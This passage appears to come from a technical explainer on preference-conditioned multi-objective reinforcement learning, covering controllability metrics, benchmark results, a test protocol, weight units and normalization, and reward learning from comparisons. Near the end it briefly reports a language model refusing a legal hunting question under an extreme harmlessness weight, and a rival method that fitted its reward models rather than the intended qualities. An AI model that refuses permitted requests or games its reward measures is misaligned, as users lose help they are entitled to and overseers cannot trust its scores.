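A policy can have a high hypervolume and a low ordering score. On problem 5c, Pareto Set Learning and the benchmark's own PPO agent reached similar shares of the ideal hypervolume (0.924 and 0.898), but their ordering scores were 0.647 and 0.916, equivalent to average correlations of about 0.29 and 0.83. On a problem with 100 kinds of demand and five objectives, replacing an ordinary network with a graph network that used attention raised hypervolume from 7.9 million to 33.7 million but lowered the ordering score from 0.82 to 0.54. A score of 0.54 is barely better than if the policy's response were unrelated to the preference.

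The benchmark's description defines the score as the correlation between the returns and the weights, but its published algorithm correlates the returns with the same returns sorted from lowest to highest. The results agree when all the returns are different. When some are equal, the algorithm is more lenient, and would give the obedient agent a score of 1 rather than 0.94. This leniency is reasonable because an optimal policy often gives the same return for a range of weights.

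The average is a bigger problem because it can hide an objective that responds in the wrong direction. With five objectives, four correlations of 1 and one of −1 still give an ordering score of 0.8. Huang and colleagues report a milder example. They measure rank accuracy, the share of request pairs in which the higher weight produced the higher return. Their advantage-level method averaged 0.811 in ProtoMotions, but it scored 0.944 for arm swing and 0.532 for smoothness, close to the roughly 0.5 expected from guessing.

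### Controllability for each objective

De las Heras Molins and colleagues define controllability as the degree to which changes in preference produce the desired changes in behaviour. For objective $d$, it is

$$\mathrm{CO}^d = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[f^d(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{v}(\mathbf{w}))\big]$$

where $f^d$ measures how well the returns match the weights. They want it to reflect two properties: the returns should depend on the weights in a predictable way, and different weights should produce measurably different returns. The definition leaves the choice of $f^d$ open. For linear preferences, they recommend Spearman's correlation, calculated separately for each objective:

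$$\rho^d = \frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(R(W^d),\, R(V^d)\big)}{\sigma_{R(W^d)}\; \sigma_{R(V^d)}}$$

$W^d$ is the list of weights that the requests gave to objective $d$, $V^d$ is the list of returns on that objective, and $R$ replaces each number with its rank. The obedient agent has a correlation of 0.87 on both objectives and the swapped agent has −0.87. Spearman's correlation measures the first property better than the second because it uses only the order. Returns of 1.001, 1.002 and 1.003 give the same correlation as returns of 1, 5 and 10.

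The experiment compared a multi-objective PPO agent conditioned on the weights with two agents that did not receive the weights as input: ordinary PPO, trained on the sum of the rewards, and unconditioned multi-objective PPO. The environments, each with three objectives, were *Tetris*, a *Snake* game with many competing snakes, and a MOBA, a battle game between two teams of five. The researchers trained 30 agents with different random seeds for each algorithm in each environment, then evaluated the best runs on 30 evenly spaced weight vectors.

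| Environment | Agent | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Sparsity (10⁻³) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | PPO | 1.3302 | 2.307 | 0.4 | 0.788 |
| MOBA | Unconditioned | 0.3447 | 1.648 | 0.6 | 0.764 |
| MOBA | Conditioned | 0.3651 | 1.690 | 7.2 | 0.848 |
| Snake | PPO | 1.1680 | 1.990 | 0.5 | 0.783 |
| Snake | Unconditioned | 0.3098 | 1.762 | 0.4 | 0.760 |
| Snake | Conditioned | 1.0214 | 1.971 | 8.8 | 0.783 |
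| Tetris | PPO | 0.1268 | 5.680 | 0.1 | 0.651 |
| Tetris | Unconditioned | 0.1181 | 5.706 | 0.0 | 0.646 |
| Tetris | Conditioned | 0.4284 | 5.817 | 23.4 | 0.716 |

Hypervolume and expected utility favour the conditioned agent only in *Tetris*. Cosine similarity ties it with PPO in *Snake*. Sparsity separates it from the others in every environment, but by giving it the worst score. The rank correlations of the conditioned agent show much more:

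| Environment | Correlation for each objective |
|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing several lines 0.874, dropping pieces quickly 0.733, rotating pieces 0.695 |
| Snake | Food −0.160, remains of other snakes −0.655, avoiding death 0.959 |
| MOBA | Avoiding death 0.520, experience 0.737, destroying towers 0.056 |

In *Tetris*, the user can control all three objectives. In *Snake*, putting more weight on eating other snakes' remains generally made the agent eat fewer of them. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem with the reward design. The reward for remains is only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for food and −1 for dying. Even with weights of 0.8 on remains and 0.1 on each of the others, eating remains is worth 0.008, less than the 0.01 for eating food. This could explain why the weight on remains has little effect, but not why increasing it makes the agent eat fewer of them.

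The researchers chose runs by task performance and total return, so the table does not show how much controllability varies from seed to seed.

In the MOBA, hypervolume also correctly showed that PPO came close to the best observed result on all three objectives at once. PPO scored 1.3302, and the highest possible value after rescaling was $1.1^3 = 1.331$. Its expected utility was 2.307, compared with 1.690 for the conditioned agent. The conditioned agent's figure assumes that every user gets the best of its 30 outcomes, so the utility it actually achieved can't have been higher. Most users would probably have been better off with PPO, even though they could not control it.

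### When a good policy has a low correlation

If one behaviour is best for every objective, an ideal conditioned policy uses it whatever the weights. Its returns never change, so the rank correlation is undefined. PPO's results suggest the MOBA is close to this case, so the low correlation of 0.056 for towers may not be a fault. Destroying a tower also earns 4.53, by far the largest reward in that game, so even a small weight may make the agent pursue towers fully. Raising the weight further would then have no effect.

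Such plateaus are common under linear preferences. The obedient agent is optimal for every request, but its correlation is only 0.87 because its returns take just two values. Its rank accuracy is even lower, at 0.56, because Huang and colleagues count ties as failures and only 25 of its 45 pairs of requests have different returns. When points along a flat face are equally good, an optimal policy's returns are even less predictable.

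Correlated objectives lower the score further. Suppose the only solutions are (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), so the first two objectives always have equal returns. A perfect policy chooses the first solution whenever the third weight is below 0.5. Its return on the first objective is therefore 10 with weights (0, 0.9, 0.1) but 0 with weights (0.45, 0, 0.55), even though the first weight is higher. For uniformly distributed weights, the perfect policy's correlations are about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.75, so a published correlation of 0.4 could come from either a poor policy or a perfect one.

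A clearly negative correlation is easier to interpret. Suppose a test raises the weight on one objective and keeps the proportions among the others fixed. An optimal policy's return on that objective then never falls, because trading some of it for gains on the others would have been even more attractive at the lower weight, when the others counted for more. Averaging over uniformly distributed weights preserves this pattern, so an optimal policy can't have a negative correlation in such a test. The −0.655 correlation in *Snake* therefore indicates a real failure if the rest of the environment stays the same. It may not stay the same, because each game has 256 snakes and the number of remains depends on how the other snakes behave.

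A high correlation does not show that the outcomes are good. A policy that returns exactly $(w, 1-w)$ when the first weight is $w$ has a correlation of 1 on both objectives. On the ten requests at the start of this section, its average utility is 0.67, compared with 7.5 for the obedient agent.

### A test protocol

A useful test therefore has to measure both how the policy responds to the weights and how good the result is. The following steps do this for a policy with linear preferences. If the utility is non-linear, it replaces the weighted sum.

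1. Fix the list of requests before training. It should include an evenly spaced grid, the corners where one objective has all the weight, and a sweep for each objective that keeps the other weights in proportion. Huang and colleagues use 15 weights in each sweep, plus 50 random weight vectors.

2. Keep a region of weights out of training, such as every vector with a first weight between 0.55 and 0.65. New random draws are a weak test because training has usually covered very similar weights. Relabelled experience must avoid the held-out region too.

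3. Run every request from the same set of starting states, and record the average return vector and its weighted sum. This gives the utility actually achieved for each request. Failures need a separate count, because a policy can save energy by falling over. Huang's group sets all rewards after a fall to zero, so that a fall also lowers the return.

4. Train specialist policies for a few of the requests, and calculate the regret at each one:

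$$\mathrm{regret}(\mathbf{w}) = \max_{\mathbf{v} \in F \cup S} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v} - \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}(\mathbf{w})$$

$F$ contains the conditioned policy's own value vectors and $S$ those of the specialists. Including $F$ detects swaps without extra training. Including $S$ detects a policy that gives everyone the same mediocre result, provided the specialists are trained well enough. Average regret can hide a group of badly served users, so the worst case also matters. Bonin and colleagues report the share of weights at which utility falls more than 10% below a baseline, which they call abandoned preference mass. In their tests, this share tracked the harm from relabelling more closely (correlation −0.73) than a count of distinct trade-offs did (0.40), although they note that the measure comes from the same data as expected utility.

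5. Calculate the rank correlation for each objective separately, along with the size of the change in its return. Then, for the same requests, calculate the correlation that the best known solutions would give. The obedient agent's 0.87 matches that benchmark exactly, so its distance from 1 is not a fault.

6. Put a policy that never sees the weights through the same requests, and report every training seed for both policies. If the unconditioned policy achieves more utility at most weights, as PPO probably did in the MOBA, the conditioned policy is not yet worth using there, however well it responds.

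## Setting the preference at deployment, and what this fixes in reward design

The simplest way to give a conditioned policy its preference is a slider for each objective. This suits users who already know how much of one objective they would trade for another, but most don't. Hayes and colleagues describe a reservoir that serves farmers, a power company and people living on the shore, whose preferences nobody could write down accurately. They suggest showing the available policies to a local council or government, which can then pick an outcome without stating its preferences as a formula. This also takes the decision away from the engineers, who would otherwise have to guess what the public wants.

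The program can build a display of possible outcomes by running the conditioned policy at many weight vectors and recording the average returns. The user picks an outcome, and the program runs the policy with the weights that produced it. The outcomes may cluster in one part of the Pareto front and leave gaps in another, and they are hard to plot with more than three objectives.

Comparing outcomes is easier for the user. In the delivery robot example, a user with linear preferences who prefers A = (8, 2) to B = (5, 6) must give speed a weight above 4/7. A is the best available policy at every such weight, so one question is enough. Larger fronts require more questions, and people sometimes answer inconsistently. One method that Hayes and colleagues describe fits a Gaussian process, a flexible curve with a margin of error at each point, to the user's answers. It assumes that more of any objective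 never makes an outcome worse.

### A weight needs units

Hayes and colleagues define a weight as the amount that one unit of an objective adds to the weighted sum. The same number therefore means something else when the unit changes. Suppose that in ten seconds a robot can run 20 metres using 6 kilojoules or walk 15 metres using 2 kilojoules. With a weight of 0.5 on distance and 0.5 on saving energy, the scores are:

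| Unit of energy | Running | Walking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilojoules | 10 − 3 = 7 | 7.5 − 1 = 6.5 | Running |
| Joules | 10 − 3,000 = −2,990 | 7.5 − 1,000 = −992.5 | Walking |

In kilojoules, equal weights make a metre worth one kilojoule. In joules, they make it worth one joule, a thousandth as much. If the program multiplies objective $i$ by $c_i$, a user who wants to keep the same trade-off has to replace the weights $w_i$ with

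$$w'_i = \frac{w_i / c_i}{\sum_j w_j / c_j}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1,000 for energy and 1 for distance, so (0.5, 0.5) becomes about (0.999, 0.001).

The conversion is exact, but the network may have had little training at the new weights. With energy measured in kilojoules, running is better when the weight on distance is above 4/9, which is true of 56% of uniformly drawn weights. With energy in joules, the threshold is about 0.99875, so a program that draws weights uniformly would draw one that favors running in about one of every 800 episodes.

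Units matter just as much when an objective has no physical unit. In the restaurant-booking task that Yang and colleagues used, each turn of the dialogue gives a reward of −1 and a successful booking gives 20. With weight $w$ on success, a booking is worth $20w/(1-w)$ turns, which is 5 turns at 0.2 and 20 turns at 0.5. At any weight above about 0.56, a certain booking is worth more than the 25 turns of the longest possible dialogue, so a user who chooses such a weight is asking for success almost regardless of how long the dialogue takes.

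### Normalization and its pitfalls

A common remedy is to rescale each objective by its range:

$$\tilde{V}_i = \frac{V_i - V_i^{\min}}{V_i^{\max} - V_i^{\min}}$$

For the robot, distance has a range of 5 metres and energy has a range of 4 kilojoules. Equal weights therefore make 5 metres worth 4 kilojoules whichever units the designer uses, and running and walking now tie.

But the meaning of a weight now depends on the range of each objective. If training produces a clumsy gait that covers 15 metres and uses 22 kilojoules, the energy range grows from 4 to 20 kilojoules, and equal weights make 5 metres worth 20 kilojoules. Running then scores higher than walking, although the user has not changed the weights and nobody would choose the clumsy gait. MOPPO's running standard deviation makes the meaning of the weights drift in the same way during training. Normalization also inflates the importance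 of objectives that hardly vary. If every gait covered between 15 and 15.1 metres, that 10-centimetre difference would count as much as the whole range of energy use with equal weights.

Dividing rewards by a fixed number only changes their unit. Subtracting a constant from the return of a whole episode is also harmless, because it shifts every policy's score by the same amount. But subtracting a constant from the reward at each step changes the objective when episodes vary in length. In the booking task, every turn has a reward of −1, so subtracting the average turn reward leaves zero for every turn and removes the reward for brevity.

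Lee and colleagues chose training weights for language models using a smoothed version of each reward's rank within the batch, a number between 0 and 1. Otherwise, an objective with numerically larger rewards would have dominated the choice. They used these ranks only to choose the weights and trained the policy on the raw rewards. Training on ranks would have discarded the size of the differences, so a tiny improvement and a huge one could have counted the same. However, because the policy is trained on raw rewards, the effect of an 80% weight still depends on the scale of each reward.

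Reward scale has a different effect when a method compares rewards with weights directly. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to increase its weighted reward, but adds a penalty when the squared distance between its average rewards and the weight vector exceeds a threshold. Suppose the weights are (0.5, 0.5), the average rewards are (2, 1), and the threshold is close to zero. Both rewards are above their weights, so the penalty pushes both down. Dividing the rewards by 4 gives (0.5, 0.25) for the same responses, and the penalty now pushes the second reward up.

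Fixing the scales before training avoids the drift. If the program stores them with the policy, the user can enter an exchange rate in familiar units and the program can convert it to weights. With scales of 5 metres and 4 kilojoules, a user who considers a metre worth 0.8 kilojoules gets weights of (0.5, 0.5).

### Inferring a hidden preference

Sometimes the user can rate results but can't state weights, or a new task comes with a single score. Yang and colleagues use a trained policy to search for weights that fit such a score:

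1. The program starts with a normal distribution over weight vectors, restricted to valid ones. Its mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is adjustable and its spread $\sigma$ is fixed.
2. It draws a weight vector, runs the policy with it for an episode, and records the total score.
3. It moves $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ towards weights that scored well, using a policy-gradient method combined with random search.

If $r_t$ is the score received at step $t$, the search looks for

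$$\arg\max_{\boldsymbol{\mu}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w} \sim \mathcal{N}(\boldsymbol{\mu}, \sigma)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\pi(\cdot \mid \cdot,\, \mathbf{w})}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]\right]$$

The network does not change during the search. With six objectives, the program has only five free numbers to find, so it needs far fewer episodes than training. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent trained for 32,000 episodes, and each search took 100.

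Yang and colleagues tested the search on tasks that scored only one objective, so the true weight was 1 on that objective and 0 on the rest. The search worked well on Fruit Tree Navigation with a tree of depth 6. After 15 episodes, the inferred weight on the scored nutrient was 0.96 for protein, 0.91 for carbohydrates, 0.95 for fats, and 0.75 for both vitamins and minerals.

The *Super Mario Bros.* results were much further from the truth:

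| Only objective scored | Inferred weight on it | Objective with the largest inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| Moving forward | 0.53 | Moving forward (0.53) |
| Saving time | 0.22 | Staying alive (0.25) |
| Staying alive | 0.35 | Staying alive (0.35) |
| Collecting coins | 0.70 | Collecting coins (0.70) |
| Defeating enemies | 0.23 | Collecting coins (0.39) |

Yang and colleagues describe the alignment as good, which is fair for coins and forward movement. In the time and enemies tasks, though, the search gave the correct objective barely more than the 0.2 it would get under equal weights, and it gave the largest weight to a different one.

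One policy can be best for a whole range of weights, so the errors in the table may have reduced the agent's performance less than their size suggests. We could check this from the scores the agent earned with its inferred weights, but the published table gives only the weights.

Yang and colleagues also ran the search on the game's own score. The search gave a weight of 0.37 to moving forward and 0.23 to saving time, which they consider consistent with the usual human strategy of running to the flag. There are no true weights to check these against, and the search returns the best weights it can find even when the score depends on something outside the five objectives.

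### Learning the rewards from comparisons

The methods so far assume that the designer has already written a reward for each objective. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn the reward vector itself from comparisons. A teacher sees two short clips of behaviour and a weight vector, and picks the clip that is better under those weights or calls it a tie. A network predicts a reward vector for each step, and the program adds these up, with discounting, to get a predicted return $\hat{\mathbf{G}}$ for each clip. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, converts the returns into a probability that the teacher prefers clip 1 to clip 0:

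$$P(1 \succ 0 \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{G}}_1)}{\exp(\mathbf{w} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{G}}_0) + \exp(\mathbf{w} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{G}}_1)}$$

If the predicted returns are (1, 2) for clip 1 and (3, 1) for clip 0, the predicted probability that the teacher prefers clip 1 is 0.38 at equal weights and 0.60 at weights of (0.2, 0.8). Training adjusts the reward network to make the teacher's answers more probable. Envelope Q-learning then trains a conditioned policy on the predicted rewards. The program collects more answers from the teacher as the policy improves, and after each round it recalculates the rewards of all stored steps.

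Mu and colleagues prove that comparisons on one objective at a time are enough, in principle, to identify the whole Pareto front, including its concave parts. Their learning algorithm still maximizes a weighted sum, however, so the result does not apply to it. Single-objective comparisons also can't determine the exchange rate between objectives. Doubling every predicted reward for speed doesn't change how the clips rank on speed, but it can reverse their order at mixed weights. The program therefore needs comparisons at mixed weights too. These are awkward for a person to make, because someone asked which clip is better "if speed counts for 30% and safety for 70%" first needs to know what the percentages refer to.

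The experiments avoided this difficulty by using a scripted teacher, a program that calculates each answer from the true rewards and never makes a mistake. It also answered far more questions than a person could. Each round covered 300 pairs of clips at ten weight vectors, or 3,000 answers. The baseline was envelope Q-learning trained directly on the true rewards, and each method ran with five random seeds:

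| Task | Expected utility, compared with the baseline | Hypervolume, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Similar | – |
| Fruit Tree Navigation | Similar | Higher |
| Resource Gathering | Approached the best level | Less favourable |
| Energy storage | Higher | Similar |
| Motorway driving | Higher | Higher |

In Resource Gathering, an agent collects gold and a gem while avoiding two enemies. Mu and colleagues suggest that the reward network was imprecise there because the true rewards are rare and take only the values −1, 0 and 1.

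The paper attributes the better results on the last two tasks to comparisons guiding learning more flexibly than fixed rewards. On the motorway, the baseline improved, got much worse and then recovered slowly, perhaps because it first learned to drive fast and only later to avoid collisions. But the scripted teacher bases its answers on the same true rewards, so the comparisons can't add information about the task. If the advantage is real, the learned rewards must be easier to train on, for example because they spread the penalty for a crash over the steps that led to it. The tests show that accurate comparisons can replace a written reward on these tasks, but not whether human answers would work as well.

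### Which mistakes a new weight can repair

Hayes and colleagues give the example of a household robot that breaks a vase. If the robot has a single reward, its engineer learns only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. With separate objectives, the engineer learns that swerving would have almost eliminated the risk to the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner may think the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, which is an error in the value estimate. If the owner instead accepts the estimate and considers the risk worth taking, the robot had the wrong utility function. If the utility is linear, changing the weights corrects the utility function but not the value estimate.

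A preference-conditioned policy lets an operator correct a badly chosen weight without retraining. Suppose a booking agent has learned two behaviours. The quick one takes 5 turns and succeeds 70% of the time, for returns of −5 on turns and 14 on success. The thorough one takes 9 turns and succeeds 95% of the time, for returns of −9 and 19. The designer sets the weights to 0.7 on turns and 0.3 on success, so the agent uses the quick behaviour, which has a weighted return of 0.7, against −0.6 for the thorough one. When customers complain about failed bookings, the operator changes both weights to 0.5. The thorough behaviour now scores 5 against 4.5, and the agent switches to it. In the booking experiments of Yang and colleagues, the success rate of conditioned agents rose with the weight on success, while the success rate of agents trained for one fixed weighting stayed the same.

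**A missing objective.** Yang and colleagues also point out that an agent with a high weight on success may still annoy the customer, for example by asking them to repeat something, as long as the booking succeeds. Suppose the thorough behaviour includes three such requests, and a more polite one takes 10 turns with the same success rate, for a return of (−10, 19). The polite behaviour is dominated by the thorough one, so no positive weights select it. More weight on brevity may reduce the requests, since each takes a turn, but it also favours giving up early. The designer has to add an objective for politeness and train again. Old recordings can help because they show every request to repeat something, but they may contain few polite dialogues to learn from.

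**A badly measured objective.** In the energy-storage task of Mu and colleagues, the agent balances the cost of buying electricity against the life of the storage system. The reward for storage life is −1 for every step in which the system discharges, whatever the amount. Suppose the system is a battery that must deliver 8 kilowatt-hours, and that the true wear in each step is the square of the amount discharged. Four steps of 2 kilowatt-hours cause 16 units of wear and a penalty of 4, while one step of 8 kilowatt-hours causes 64 units of wear and a penalty of 1. If the two plans cost the same, an agent that gives any positive weight to battery life will prefer the more damaging one.

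**An extreme weight on a faulty measure.** Now suppose the gentle plan costs 10 and the damaging plan 12. With a weight of 0.3 on battery life, the gentle plan scores −8.2 and the damaging one −8.7, so the agent chooses the gentle plan despite the faulty measure, because it costs less. If an operator who worries about the battery raises that weight to 0.8, the scores become −5.2 and −3.2. The agent then switches to the damaging plan, and wear quadruples.

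A user's utility may fall outside the family the policy was trained on. Hayes and colleagues mention a traveller who usually balances time and cost over many journeys but needs a different balance on the day of an important meeting. Suppose a car takes 20 minutes on four days out of five and 70 minutes on the fifth, for an average of 30. A train always takes 35 minutes and costs the same. The car is faster on average and costs no more, so a policy trained on weighted sums has no reason to take the train. If the meeting starts in 40 minutes, the car has an 80% chance of arriving on time, while the train is certain to. Putting more weight on time doesn't help, because it favours the car even more. The designer could add lateness as another objective, which would make the user's utility linear again, but the policy would need training on it.

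### Language models

Lee and colleagues put the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train one language model to respond to them. Asked which animals to hunt for fun, the model lists several when all the weight is on helpfulness. At equal weights, it adds advice about local laws and licences, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer. The refusal looks like another result of putting extreme weight on an imperfect measure, since hunting is often legal. To test whether the results depended on particular reward models, Lee and colleagues scored the same responses with reward models that weren't used in training. Their method still outperformed its rivals, but the scores of one rival, which writes target rewards into the prompt, collapsed, probably because it had fitted the original reward models instead of the qualities they were supposed to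 measure. A missing objective may be less of a problem for language models than for the booking agent. When Lee and colleagues changed only the objectives named in the prompt, a model trained on one pair of objectives covered most of a front for another pair, with a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's. Both pairs included helpfulness, so only one objective was new.
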